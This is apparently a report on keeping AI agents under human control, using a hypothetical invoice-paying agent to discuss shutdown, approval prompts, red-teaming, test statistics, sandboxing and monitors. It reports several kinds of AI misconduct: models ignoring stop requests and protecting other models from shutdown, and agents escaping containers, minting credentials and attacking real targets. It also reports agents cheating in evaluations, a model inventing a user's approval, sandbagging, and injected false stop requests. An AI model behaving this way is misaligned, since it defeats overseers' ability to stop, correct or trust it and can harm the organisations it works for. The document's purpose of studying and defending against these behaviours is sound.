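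An agent in a real product can still mistake reality for a test. Anthropic says that many of its training tasks are simulations, which may make a model more likely to assume it is in one when it is unsure. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use. The invoice agent's maker first tests it with a dummy bank. If the maker then connects the real account without updating instructions that describe a test account, the agent would make real payments that, according to its instructions, were harmless.

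## Whether people can stop and correct a running agent

Suppose the invoice agent's makers discover that it has been paying real bills under instructions written for a dummy account. To prevent further loss, five things have to go right:

1. Someone notices the problem.
2. Someone with the authority to stop the agent decides to do so.
3. The stop reaches every running copy of the agent and whatever it has set in motion.
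4. The agent halts, because the model complies or because the harness leaves it no choice.
5. Somebody can undo the damage already done.

All of this takes time, so people keep control only if

detection time + decision time + halting time < time to irreversible harm

The time available to stop an agent and correct its actions runs from its first harmful step until the damage can no longer be reversed. If a bank lets a company recall a payment for a day, the company has a day to act, but with instant payments it has a few seconds.

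### Where the chain breaks

People who notice a problem may still do nothing. On February 27, 2026, a man got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and passengers walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) uses the case to argue that, besides a stop button, someone must decide who may stop a system, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. The danger on the escalator was visible and anyone could press the button, but an agent's mistakes are usually visible only to its owner, and an employee who halts a payment run without good reason may be held responsible.

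Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, which covers AI harms of every kind. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. When a stop was feasible but didn't happen, people mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene in cases of deepfakes and fraud, and the technical means in cases involving agents and physical machines.

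A shutdown can also miss some copies of an agent. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack on Hugging Face. Six days later, they had to shut down another version that was still running. The agents had also left behind 22 administrator accounts, which OpenAI removed, and 311 storage areas they had used for messages, which it disabled.

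Stopping can do harm too. Perez points out that an abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. If someone halts the invoice agent after the bank payment but before the ledger entry, the bill still looks unpaid, and the next run may pay it again.

### Incidents against the clock

Three of the incidents described earlier show how differently the time can divide up. OpenAI appears twice because it had two chances to act.

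| Incident | From the start until someone noticed | From then until a full stop | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Longer than the deletion took | Nothing left to stop | Live database and its backups deleted in nine seconds |
| OpenAI, June | About a day | Eight days | Agents controlled the package server |
| OpenAI, July | Eleven days | About a day for the test, ten for the last copy of the model | Agents had copied private code from Hugging Face |
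| UK institute | Up to three days | Under an hour | None found |

At PocketOS, no person could have reacted fast enough to stop the deletion. Only a check beforehand or a way to reverse it, such as the 48-hour delay Railway added later, could have helped.

The UK institute stopped its runs quickly once an alert reached its security staff, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. A company that reports only how fast it responded to an alert may therefore omit most of the delay.

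In June, by contrast, the alert came within about a day, on June 27, but OpenAI staff let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the July break-in, which relied on different flaws. But the responders had already identified the agents' message board, and that information did not reach the leaders who handled the server's crash eight days later.

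OpenAI received its first alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, more than eleven days after agents had got back online and almost eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Even then, the agents moved faster than the response. Less than three hours after the alert, according to OpenAI's chronology, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. At 16:50, an agent was still taking control of machines. The link to Hugging Face emerged only on July 20.

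OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity by default. The company is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once and to end a test if nobody answers the alert, and it plans to specify who may make these decisions. An hour would have been short compared with the two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, but 400 times too long for PocketOS.

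### Early experiments on shutdown

Perez notes that people can stop an agent from outside the model, for instance by cancelling its credentials, regardless of what the model writes. But people often try to stop an agent by typing to it, as Summer Yue did while her agent was deleting her email, and whether that works depends on the model.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known early experiment in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the design. Thirteen models solved a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model received a warning that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

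These models had instructions to finish the problems but none to allow shutdown. When the user's message also told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. According to Perez, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where a company would normally put a standing rule.

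A team at Google DeepMind thought that ambiguous instructions explained the result better than a drive to survive. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1,000 times per condition. The scoring was stricter because any response other than going straight to shutdown counted as a failure, even trying to save work first.

| What the model had been told | Complied at once |
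|---|---|
| Finish the problems | 7% |
| Finish the problems, but allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. The threat of replacement made no difference, though it should have if the models valued their own survival. In a third of Gemini's failures under the original instructions, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

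A commenter on the post objected that this did not remove the underlying concern, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, and a model may recognise this but give more weight to a clear instruction. Developers cannot write a clear instruction for every harmful shortcut that a more capable model might find. One of the researchers replied that a drive to finish the assigned task was enough to explain the results, and that the results were no longer evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. Researchers at Palisade also attribute much of the behaviour to a drive to complete tasks.

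The reply shows that a survival drive is a poor explanation for this experiment, but it is less reassuring about control, because a manager who types "stop" in an emergency needs the agent to stop whatever its motive for continuing. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single task in which continuing did no real harm, and that the problem was largely confined to Grok 4 once models were told to allow shutdown. These are good reasons not to infer that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They also mean that the study cannot show how often an ordinary company's agent would ignore an instruction to stop.

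### Newer tests of stop requests

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a more ordinary interruption, though on older models. An agent checking the health of a server received a notice to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. Neither model mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs with the same set-up.

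Munirathinam then had the harness end the loop as soon as the notice appeared. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, whereas the models stopped by themselves in only 23% of runs on the same task. This is unsurprising because the harness left the models no choice, but that is also the argument for building the stop into the harness.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), the largest test of current models, took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut them off at different points and added one of six stop requests, such as a plain "stop now" or a notice that the token budget was nearly used up. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. Seven models each faced 9,000 tests, 63,000 in all. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings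 of real developers' sessions.

The researchers also ran a smaller version in which the request was plain text that nobody could verify. In a third test, they hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent would read, so that stopping was the mistake. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks done by typing commands:

| Model | Ignored a verifiable stop | Ignored an unverifiable stop | Obeyed a false stop |
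|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that readily obeys its owner may also obey an impostor if it has no way to verify the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both, and Qwen often stopped for neither. Fable 5's results suggest that it was cautious about unverified text in general, which is sensible if strangers can write to the agent. Perez describes a real case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. If the invoice agent stopped whenever an email told it to, any supplier could halt the company's payments.

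Verification did not prevent every failure. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the agent had checked the signature and found it valid. Kimi K3 confirmed one request but asked for a delay because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". After a budget warning with an instruction to stop, it tried to work faster. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the agent silently issued its next command, so a company that looked only for explicit refusals would miss them.

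Even the lowest rates of ignoring a stop matter when many agents are running. If each of 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the Hugging Face message board, independently ignored a stop with a probability of 0.3%, three or four would carry on, on average, and the chance that all of them stopped would be under 3%. The real figure could be better or worse, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice.

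Biyani and colleagues recorded only how an agent answered a stop request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have had a perfect score. All the goals also came from the assigned task, so the results are weak evidence about a model that had acquired harmful goals in training. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California found models acting to protect other models from shutdown, which is a concern for a company that relies on one agent to shut down another.

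### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt makes the agent wait before it acts, so a person has time to decide and can stop the action by refusing. Coding agents have used such prompts widely, but people who see dozens of them a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to carry out a particular action. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. At one point, Anthropic replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

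Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected six commands that the check would have allowed, so adding their rejections to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have read more carefully if the database had been their own. But Alexey Grigorev read the announcement of the command that deleted his own database, and thought it reasonable. Anthropic also sells the product and wanted to justify replacing most prompts with the automatic check, which it made the default for many users in August.

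Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

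Experienced users thus seem to supervise the agent generally instead of approving each step. This is reasonable while mistakes are easy to reverse, but it means users must again notice a mistake in time to stop the agent. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest now run for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch every step of those. All these figures come from people using a coding tool, and a finance manager approving payments might behave differently.

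### More approvals, or fewer and better placed?

One argument for requiring more approvals is that people know things that are not in an agent's records. A finance manager, for example, may have heard that morning that a supplier's email account had been hacked. Automatic checks also miss some problems, as Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code showed. Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

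But each extra prompt takes attention from the others. In the experiment, testers early in a session were more than three times as likely to catch the dangerous command as those who had already seen 50 prompts. If every action required approval, people would make most decisions after the 50th prompt. Reducing the number of prompts is not enough, because even early in a session testers missed the dangerous command more than four times in five.

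What people are asked to approve may matter more. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. Anthropic did not test whether reviewers catch more problems when prompts are rare and reserved for irreversible actions, so the case for that arrangement is inferred from these results.

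On balance, the evidence favours requiring fewer approvals, placed before actions that cannot be undone, and giving people longer to reverse everything else. The invoice agent currently asks the manager about every bill over €1,000, including the monthly rent, but no smaller bills. It would be better for the agent to ask about the first payment to any new bank account, whatever the amount, and show the manager the old account number next to the new one. The harness could hold all other payments until five o'clock, giving the manager hours to notice and cancel a strange one.

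## What red-teaming and testing can show

A finance manager can check only a few of an invoice agent's payments, so the company needs evidence about the rest before it lets the agent pay bills alone. Most of that evidence comes from tests. Some tests give the agent ordinary work and count its mistakes. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make it fail. A single failure in either kind of test proves that such a failure is possible. Showing that failures are rare takes far more runs, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the test.

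### One test, step by step

Suppose the agent's maker wants to know how often a fraudster's email could divert a payment.

1. The threat model sets out who might cause harm, what they can do and what counts as harm. Here an outsider can send emails but cannot see the agent's replies, and harm means any payment to an account that does not belong to a real supplier.
2. The scenario is the situation the agent will face, such as a copy of the mailbox with 50 genuine bills, one hostile email and a dummy bank.
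3. The harness should be the one the company will use, with the same instructions, tools, €1,000 limit and approval rule.
4. The testers decide how many attempts to make and whether the attacker may rewrite the email after a failure.
5. For the judging, a program can check the dummy bank for wrong payments. A person or another model has to judge whether the agent's closing report hid one.
6. The metric might be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one does. The maker should choose it, and the pass mark, before seeing any results.

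Each choice can change the test result. If the judge read only the agent's closing report, an agent that diverted €900 and didn't mention it there would pass.

### Whether an agent can, and whether it does

A capability test measures whether an agent can do something when the testers try hard to get it to, while a propensity test measures whether it does so unprompted. For example, a bill for €1,800 might arrive while the finance manager is on holiday. In a capability test, the testers would tell the agent to get the bill paid without approval and see whether it manages, perhaps by splitting it into two payments of €900. In a propensity test, they would deliver the bill without that instruction and see whether the agent bypasses approval anyway.

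Anthropic ran both capability and propensity tests on Mythos 5.1. In LinuxArena, a capability test, the agent gets an ordinary task on a real Linux machine and a harmful one, such as stealing a credential, which it must hide from a monitoring model. Mythos 5.1 finished the harmful task unnoticed in about 13% of attempts when it could reason at length and 22% when it could not. Those rates do not show whether it would attempt the harmful task without being told to. In a propensity test, models had to complete tasks on a computer that opened with a login page, but they were given no password. All the released Claude models tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every run. Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks had accidentally rewarded such guessing.

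Passing a capability test proves that a model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers wrote poor prompts or allowed too little time. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers therefore switch off filters and set generous limits, as OpenAI and the UK institute did before their agents attacked real targets. A propensity test needs ordinary conditions, because unusual pressure or missing safeguards change the behaviour being measured. The institute's hacking exercise was a capability test that happened to produce evidence about propensity, but that evidence is hard to apply to ordinary use, partly because the set-up was permissive.

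### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent fails in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. After n such runs, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would still allow in 20,000 bills |
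|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 2 |

It can be hard to tell how many independent runs a test contains. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in a web browser with its strongest safeguards, making ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios that contained injected instructions. No attack succeeded. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.27%. But the ten attempts at each scenario share a task and a web page, so they may well all succeed or all fail. If they always did, the test would contain only 110 independent results, and the bound would be 2.7%.

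Small failure rates also add up when someone can keep trying, just as errors do over the steps of a long task. If a model fails on 0.5% of attempts, about the rate at which contestants beat the best-defended model in the 2026 competition, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^100, or 39%.

Real attempts vary more in their chance of success than the formula assumes. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Shade would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but it broke 31. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Applying the average rate to every scenario therefore overestimates how many an attacker can break and underestimates how quickly it can break the weak ones.

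Even a large test can miss very rare behaviour. Anthropic's broadest propensity test is an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model probes the tested model in a simulated situation, and a third model scores the results. Behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 would not appear at all in about two out of three such audits. Anthropic calls it an inherent limitation of such tests that no feasible number of sessions could characterise sufficiently rare behaviour.

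When Anthropic staff used Fable 5.1, monitoring caught it working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the agent made up a quotation in which the user gave permission.

A model could in theory misbehave this rarely on purpose to avoid detection. Anthropic tested this ability by telling models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Mythos 5.1 took the action only when the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a method for producing one. Without either, it never did so in 4,000 samples.

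### Ten failures in 122 runs

In the UK institute's hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2%. A standard calculation (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range of about 4.5% to 14.4% for the underlying rate. It treats the runs as independent draws from a single population, and they were neither independent nor from one population. AISI's counts can be divided by model:

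| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate depends on how often the institute happened to run each model, and it does not describe any one of them. If the institute had run only Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been about 21%.

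Dependence between runs also makes the interval for a single model too narrow. Later agents reused accounts that one agent had left on GitHub, so one bad run made others more likely. Some runs also shared faulty instructions. If runs fall into groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With illustrative values of m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 122 runs would be equivalent to about 44 independent runs, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 20%.

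### Tasks and harnesses unlike the real ones

Even a wider interval covers only the kinds of situation the testers thought to include. Anthropic's audit uses about 2,100 scenarios, mostly handwritten. The company lists gaps in it, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that cannot be done within the rules. At least two of these gaps match conditions in the summer's incidents. Anthropic concedes that outside evaluators caught the recent cases and its own evaluations did not. Published benchmarks also have gaps. Chu found one in their coverage of attacks that build up over several sessions.

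The tested system may also differ from the one customers get. In the Shade test, filters sent most requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, which wrote 95% of the valid responses. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8's responses, with none on the 369 from Fable 5.1. The 9.26% figure therefore describes the product under this attack fairly well but describes the new model poorly. The results from those 369 requests are also weak evidence about the new model, because the filters had rated them the least suspicious.

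When Anthropic repeated part of its audit with the filters on, Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse because the fallback models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. Simple mistakes can also affect results. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier tests had used models with their reasoning switched on.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognize even a realistic scenario as a test. It might then behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

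Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, then asked 12 models up to five questions about each. One question was whether the interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families.

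This tests capability, because the researchers asked the question outright. They reason that a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked, so they treat the scores as an upper bound on how well models spot tests unasked. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The source of the real transcripts also affected the results. Every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, so a careless choice of comparison material can change how models rank.

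Measurements of how often models suspect a test without being asked give lower figures. *SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, looked for this suspicion in the models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. It appeared in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model kept acting on what its cameras showed. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the better behaviour, because the most obvious hazards may also look most like tests. In one episode, the model noted that refusing might be the correct response, then reasoned, "But the eval probably wants the pour done," and poured the liquid.

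The reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models in *SayDo*, contained no sign of suspicion. However, a model can suspect a test without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports what researchers found when they examined the model's internal activity as well as its output. Per turn of the audit, the results were:

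| Sign that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model's output showed suspicion in 1.1% of turns, while clear internal signs of it appeared in 6.8% of turns and about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic thought these rates were low enough that, together with its other evidence, it could understand the model's behaviour reasonably well.

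The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. In an early version of Mythos 5.1, tools that translate internal activity into text suggested that the model sometimes thought its environment was fake and took an opportunity for an unauthorised action. Such translations can be wrong, but if these were right, suspicion does not always make a model look safer than it is.

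### Cheating and unreliable judges

Agents can also distort a capability test by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is against the rules or outside the task's scope. The institute examined hacking exercises in which no prompt encouraged cheating. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each of five models, all of which attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%, which would be about 67 runs.

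Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking machines that were not the target. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI infers that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not just on the model's ability.

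Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as it knows, none of its published figures are inflated. This checking takes time that testers may not have before a release.

Cheating is also hard to detect. AISI used a language model to label the runs and tested it against known examples, but still treats its counts as lower bounds. Asking the agents could not replace this step, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention it.

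If the judge misses one failure in five, n runs with no reported failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 3/(0.8n), so the bound that required 30,000 runs earlier now requires 37,500. The judge may also flag safe runs as failures. If an agent fails in 0.1% of 10,000 runs and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it will report up to 110 failures, of which at most ten are real, and someone will have to read them all to find those.

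People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. The institute had not told its agents to leave real people alone. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what they did "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, which suggests a wish granted exactly as worded. Two judges could reach different verdicts on the same transcript if one goes by the written rules and the other by what any sensible employee would assume, so testers need to decide in advance which standard applies.

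### Attackers who adapt

CAISI notes that some models have become more robust to known, fixed attacks, and that this makes security hard to benchmark. Gray Swan's work on Shade shows how much a better attacker can change the results. It trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning switched on and without the extra filters that look for injected instructions:

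| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst. A buyer who had chosen it over Fable 5.1 based on the first column would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker. Anthropic regards the new test as a stress test, not a forecast, because both attackers had trained on the scenarios used for scoring. A real fraudster would rarely have that advantage, though one who built a copy of the invoice agent could come close.

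Tests also weaken with age because newer models can find loopholes that less capable, older models missed. Anthropic had checked its training tasks for loopholes with older models, which failed to find some of them. When it later audited the tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, it found that about half rewarded using loopholes or left room for it.

### Generating scenarios automatically

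People cannot write new scenarios as fast as models change, so researchers are automating the writing. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides unsafe behaviour into 16 categories, such as drifting from the original goal or acting without authority. For each category, experts wrote seven complete scenarios, and GPT-5.4 used them as examples to generate 100 more. Another model and a set of rules filtered the generated scenarios down to 60, which gave 67 per category and 1,072 in all.

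In every scenario, GPT-5.4 plays a user who pushes the agent towards the unsafe action over at most four turns, while a program simulates the tools. In one scenario, the agent handles building permits. A summary lists a building as having passed all its inspections, but according to the records it still needs a second fire-safety check. The agent reads the records, reports after some pressure that it found nothing to block the permit, and then finalises the permit.

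The researchers ran 12 models through each scenario twice, once with a prompt that told the agent it was trusted to work independently and once with a warning about prohibited actions. On average, the judge rated 47.1% of the 25,728 runs unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were below 10%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Doubao-Seed-1.6 exceeded 70% and Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 80%. The most common failure, at 77.9%, was relying on misleading information, as in the permit case. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models but did little to prevent this failure.

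A model could have few unsafe runs by doing nothing, so Jia and colleagues also measured how much of the legitimate task each agent completed. Models with fewer unsafe runs tended to complete more of the task (rank correlation −0.85).

The judging is less certain. Human reviewers labelled 160 runs, with two reviewers per run, and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 78.1% of comparisons. They agreed with each other on only 80.0% of runs, so GPT-5.4 agreed with a reviewer almost as often as a second reviewer did. Language models used as judges mostly agreed with one another more than 85% of the time, which may partly reflect shared mistakes.

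Short test runs miss some failures. When the researchers repeated 180 scenarios with up to ten turns instead of four, using a partly different set of models, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. In the category for errors that accumulate over many steps, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

Every scenario contains a trap and a user pushing the agent into it, so the 47.1% does not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. The simulated tools also lack the ambiguity and breakdowns of real ones. GPT-5.4 helped write the scenarios, applied the pressure and served as the main judge, so a type of failure it does not recognise could be missing from all three stages. Most of the scenarios were developed from seven examples per category, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number.

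The invoice agent's maker could still use such a generator to find faults. From a few handwritten cases of a supplier changing banks, the generator could produce hundreds of variations overnight, and the maker could fix each real failure they revealed. But to estimate how often the agent will pay the wrong account, the maker would need a random sample of the company's own bills.

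## Limiting what an agent can reach and watching what it does

Even after thorough testing, the invoice agent might still pay the wrong account, so the company also needs protections that work when the model makes a mistake. Some protections limit what the agent can reach. For example, a payment tool can accept only approved accounts. Others monitor what the agent does and block an action or raise an alarm. Each protection makes the agent somewhat less useful, and using several is much safer than using one only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

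### Five limits and what they cost

An agent on its own machine can read only the files put there, whereas the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. A virtual machine provides stronger separation than a container. A container is a walled-off area that shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, while a virtual machine runs its own copy. OpenAI found that, on July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in that shared core to get out of a container and take over the machine it ran on. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk work.

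An isolated agent can still learn about its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox whose only outside connection was to language models, through internal proxies, and asked it to find out where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred its operator's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud set-up.

A filtered network lets the agent connect only to listed services, but each of those may give it a route to the rest of the internet. During the ExploitGym test, OpenAI's controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, so the agent went through the package server, which the controls allowed. Strict filtering can also make the agent useless for some jobs. AISI points out that the tools an agent will need for a long task are hard to predict.

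Credentials should grant little access and expire soon. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot copy them. Expiring soon does little good if the agent can issue itself new credentials, as agents at OpenAI did after finding a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

Least privilege applies to each tool as well as to each login. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) works through the example of a purchasing agent similar to the invoice agent. Before each order, software can check whether the vendor is on an approved list and whether the order exceeds €5,000 and so needs human approval. It cannot reliably check whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch leaves that to the ranking's design, periodic audits and human review. He argues that automatic checks suit rules that are clear, depend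 on facts available before the agent acts and prevent harm that is hard to undo. They also work best when the agent has few tools to begin with. The paper proposes a design method but reports no measurements.

Finally, the company can make mistakes reversible. Backups need separate protection, because the agents in the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases deleted the ordinary backups along with the data.

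| Limit | For the invoice agent | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | A virtual machine with only the agent's own files | The agent cannot search the shared drive for a missing delivery note |
| Filtered network | Connections only to the mail server, databases, bank and model provider | It cannot fetch bills from suppliers' websites |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | A bank token that covers one payment to one account and then expires | Payments stop if the service that issues tokens fails |
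| Least privilege for each tool | Payments only to approved accounts, and at most €5,000 a day in total | New suppliers wait for the manager, as do some bills at the end of the month |
| Reversible actions and protected backups | Payments wait until five o'clock, and a separate account holds the ledger's backups | Urgent bills go out later, and someone has to test the backups |

The daily total fixes a flaw in the original design, which only limited each payment to €1,000. A hijacked agent could have made 50 payments and lost €50,000 before anyone looked. The network filter still lets a hijacked agent send data out by email. To prevent that, the harness would also have to restrict whom the agent can email, but then the agent could not answer a new supplier.

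### What monitors read, and when they act

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that looks for signs of trouble in an agent's activity. An action monitor reads the agent's tool calls and their results. A chain-of-thought monitor also reads the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it.

A live monitor checks each action before the harness carries it out, so it can prevent harm. But it must decide quickly, without knowing what the agent will do next, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards, so it can consider the whole sequence of actions, but it may flag a payment too late to recover the money.

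In September 2026, Anthropic tested several monitors on transcripts of the first three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations. They included the safety check from Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions live, and an offline monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 that reads the chain of thought and is meant mainly to catch sabotage.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
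|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about half the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

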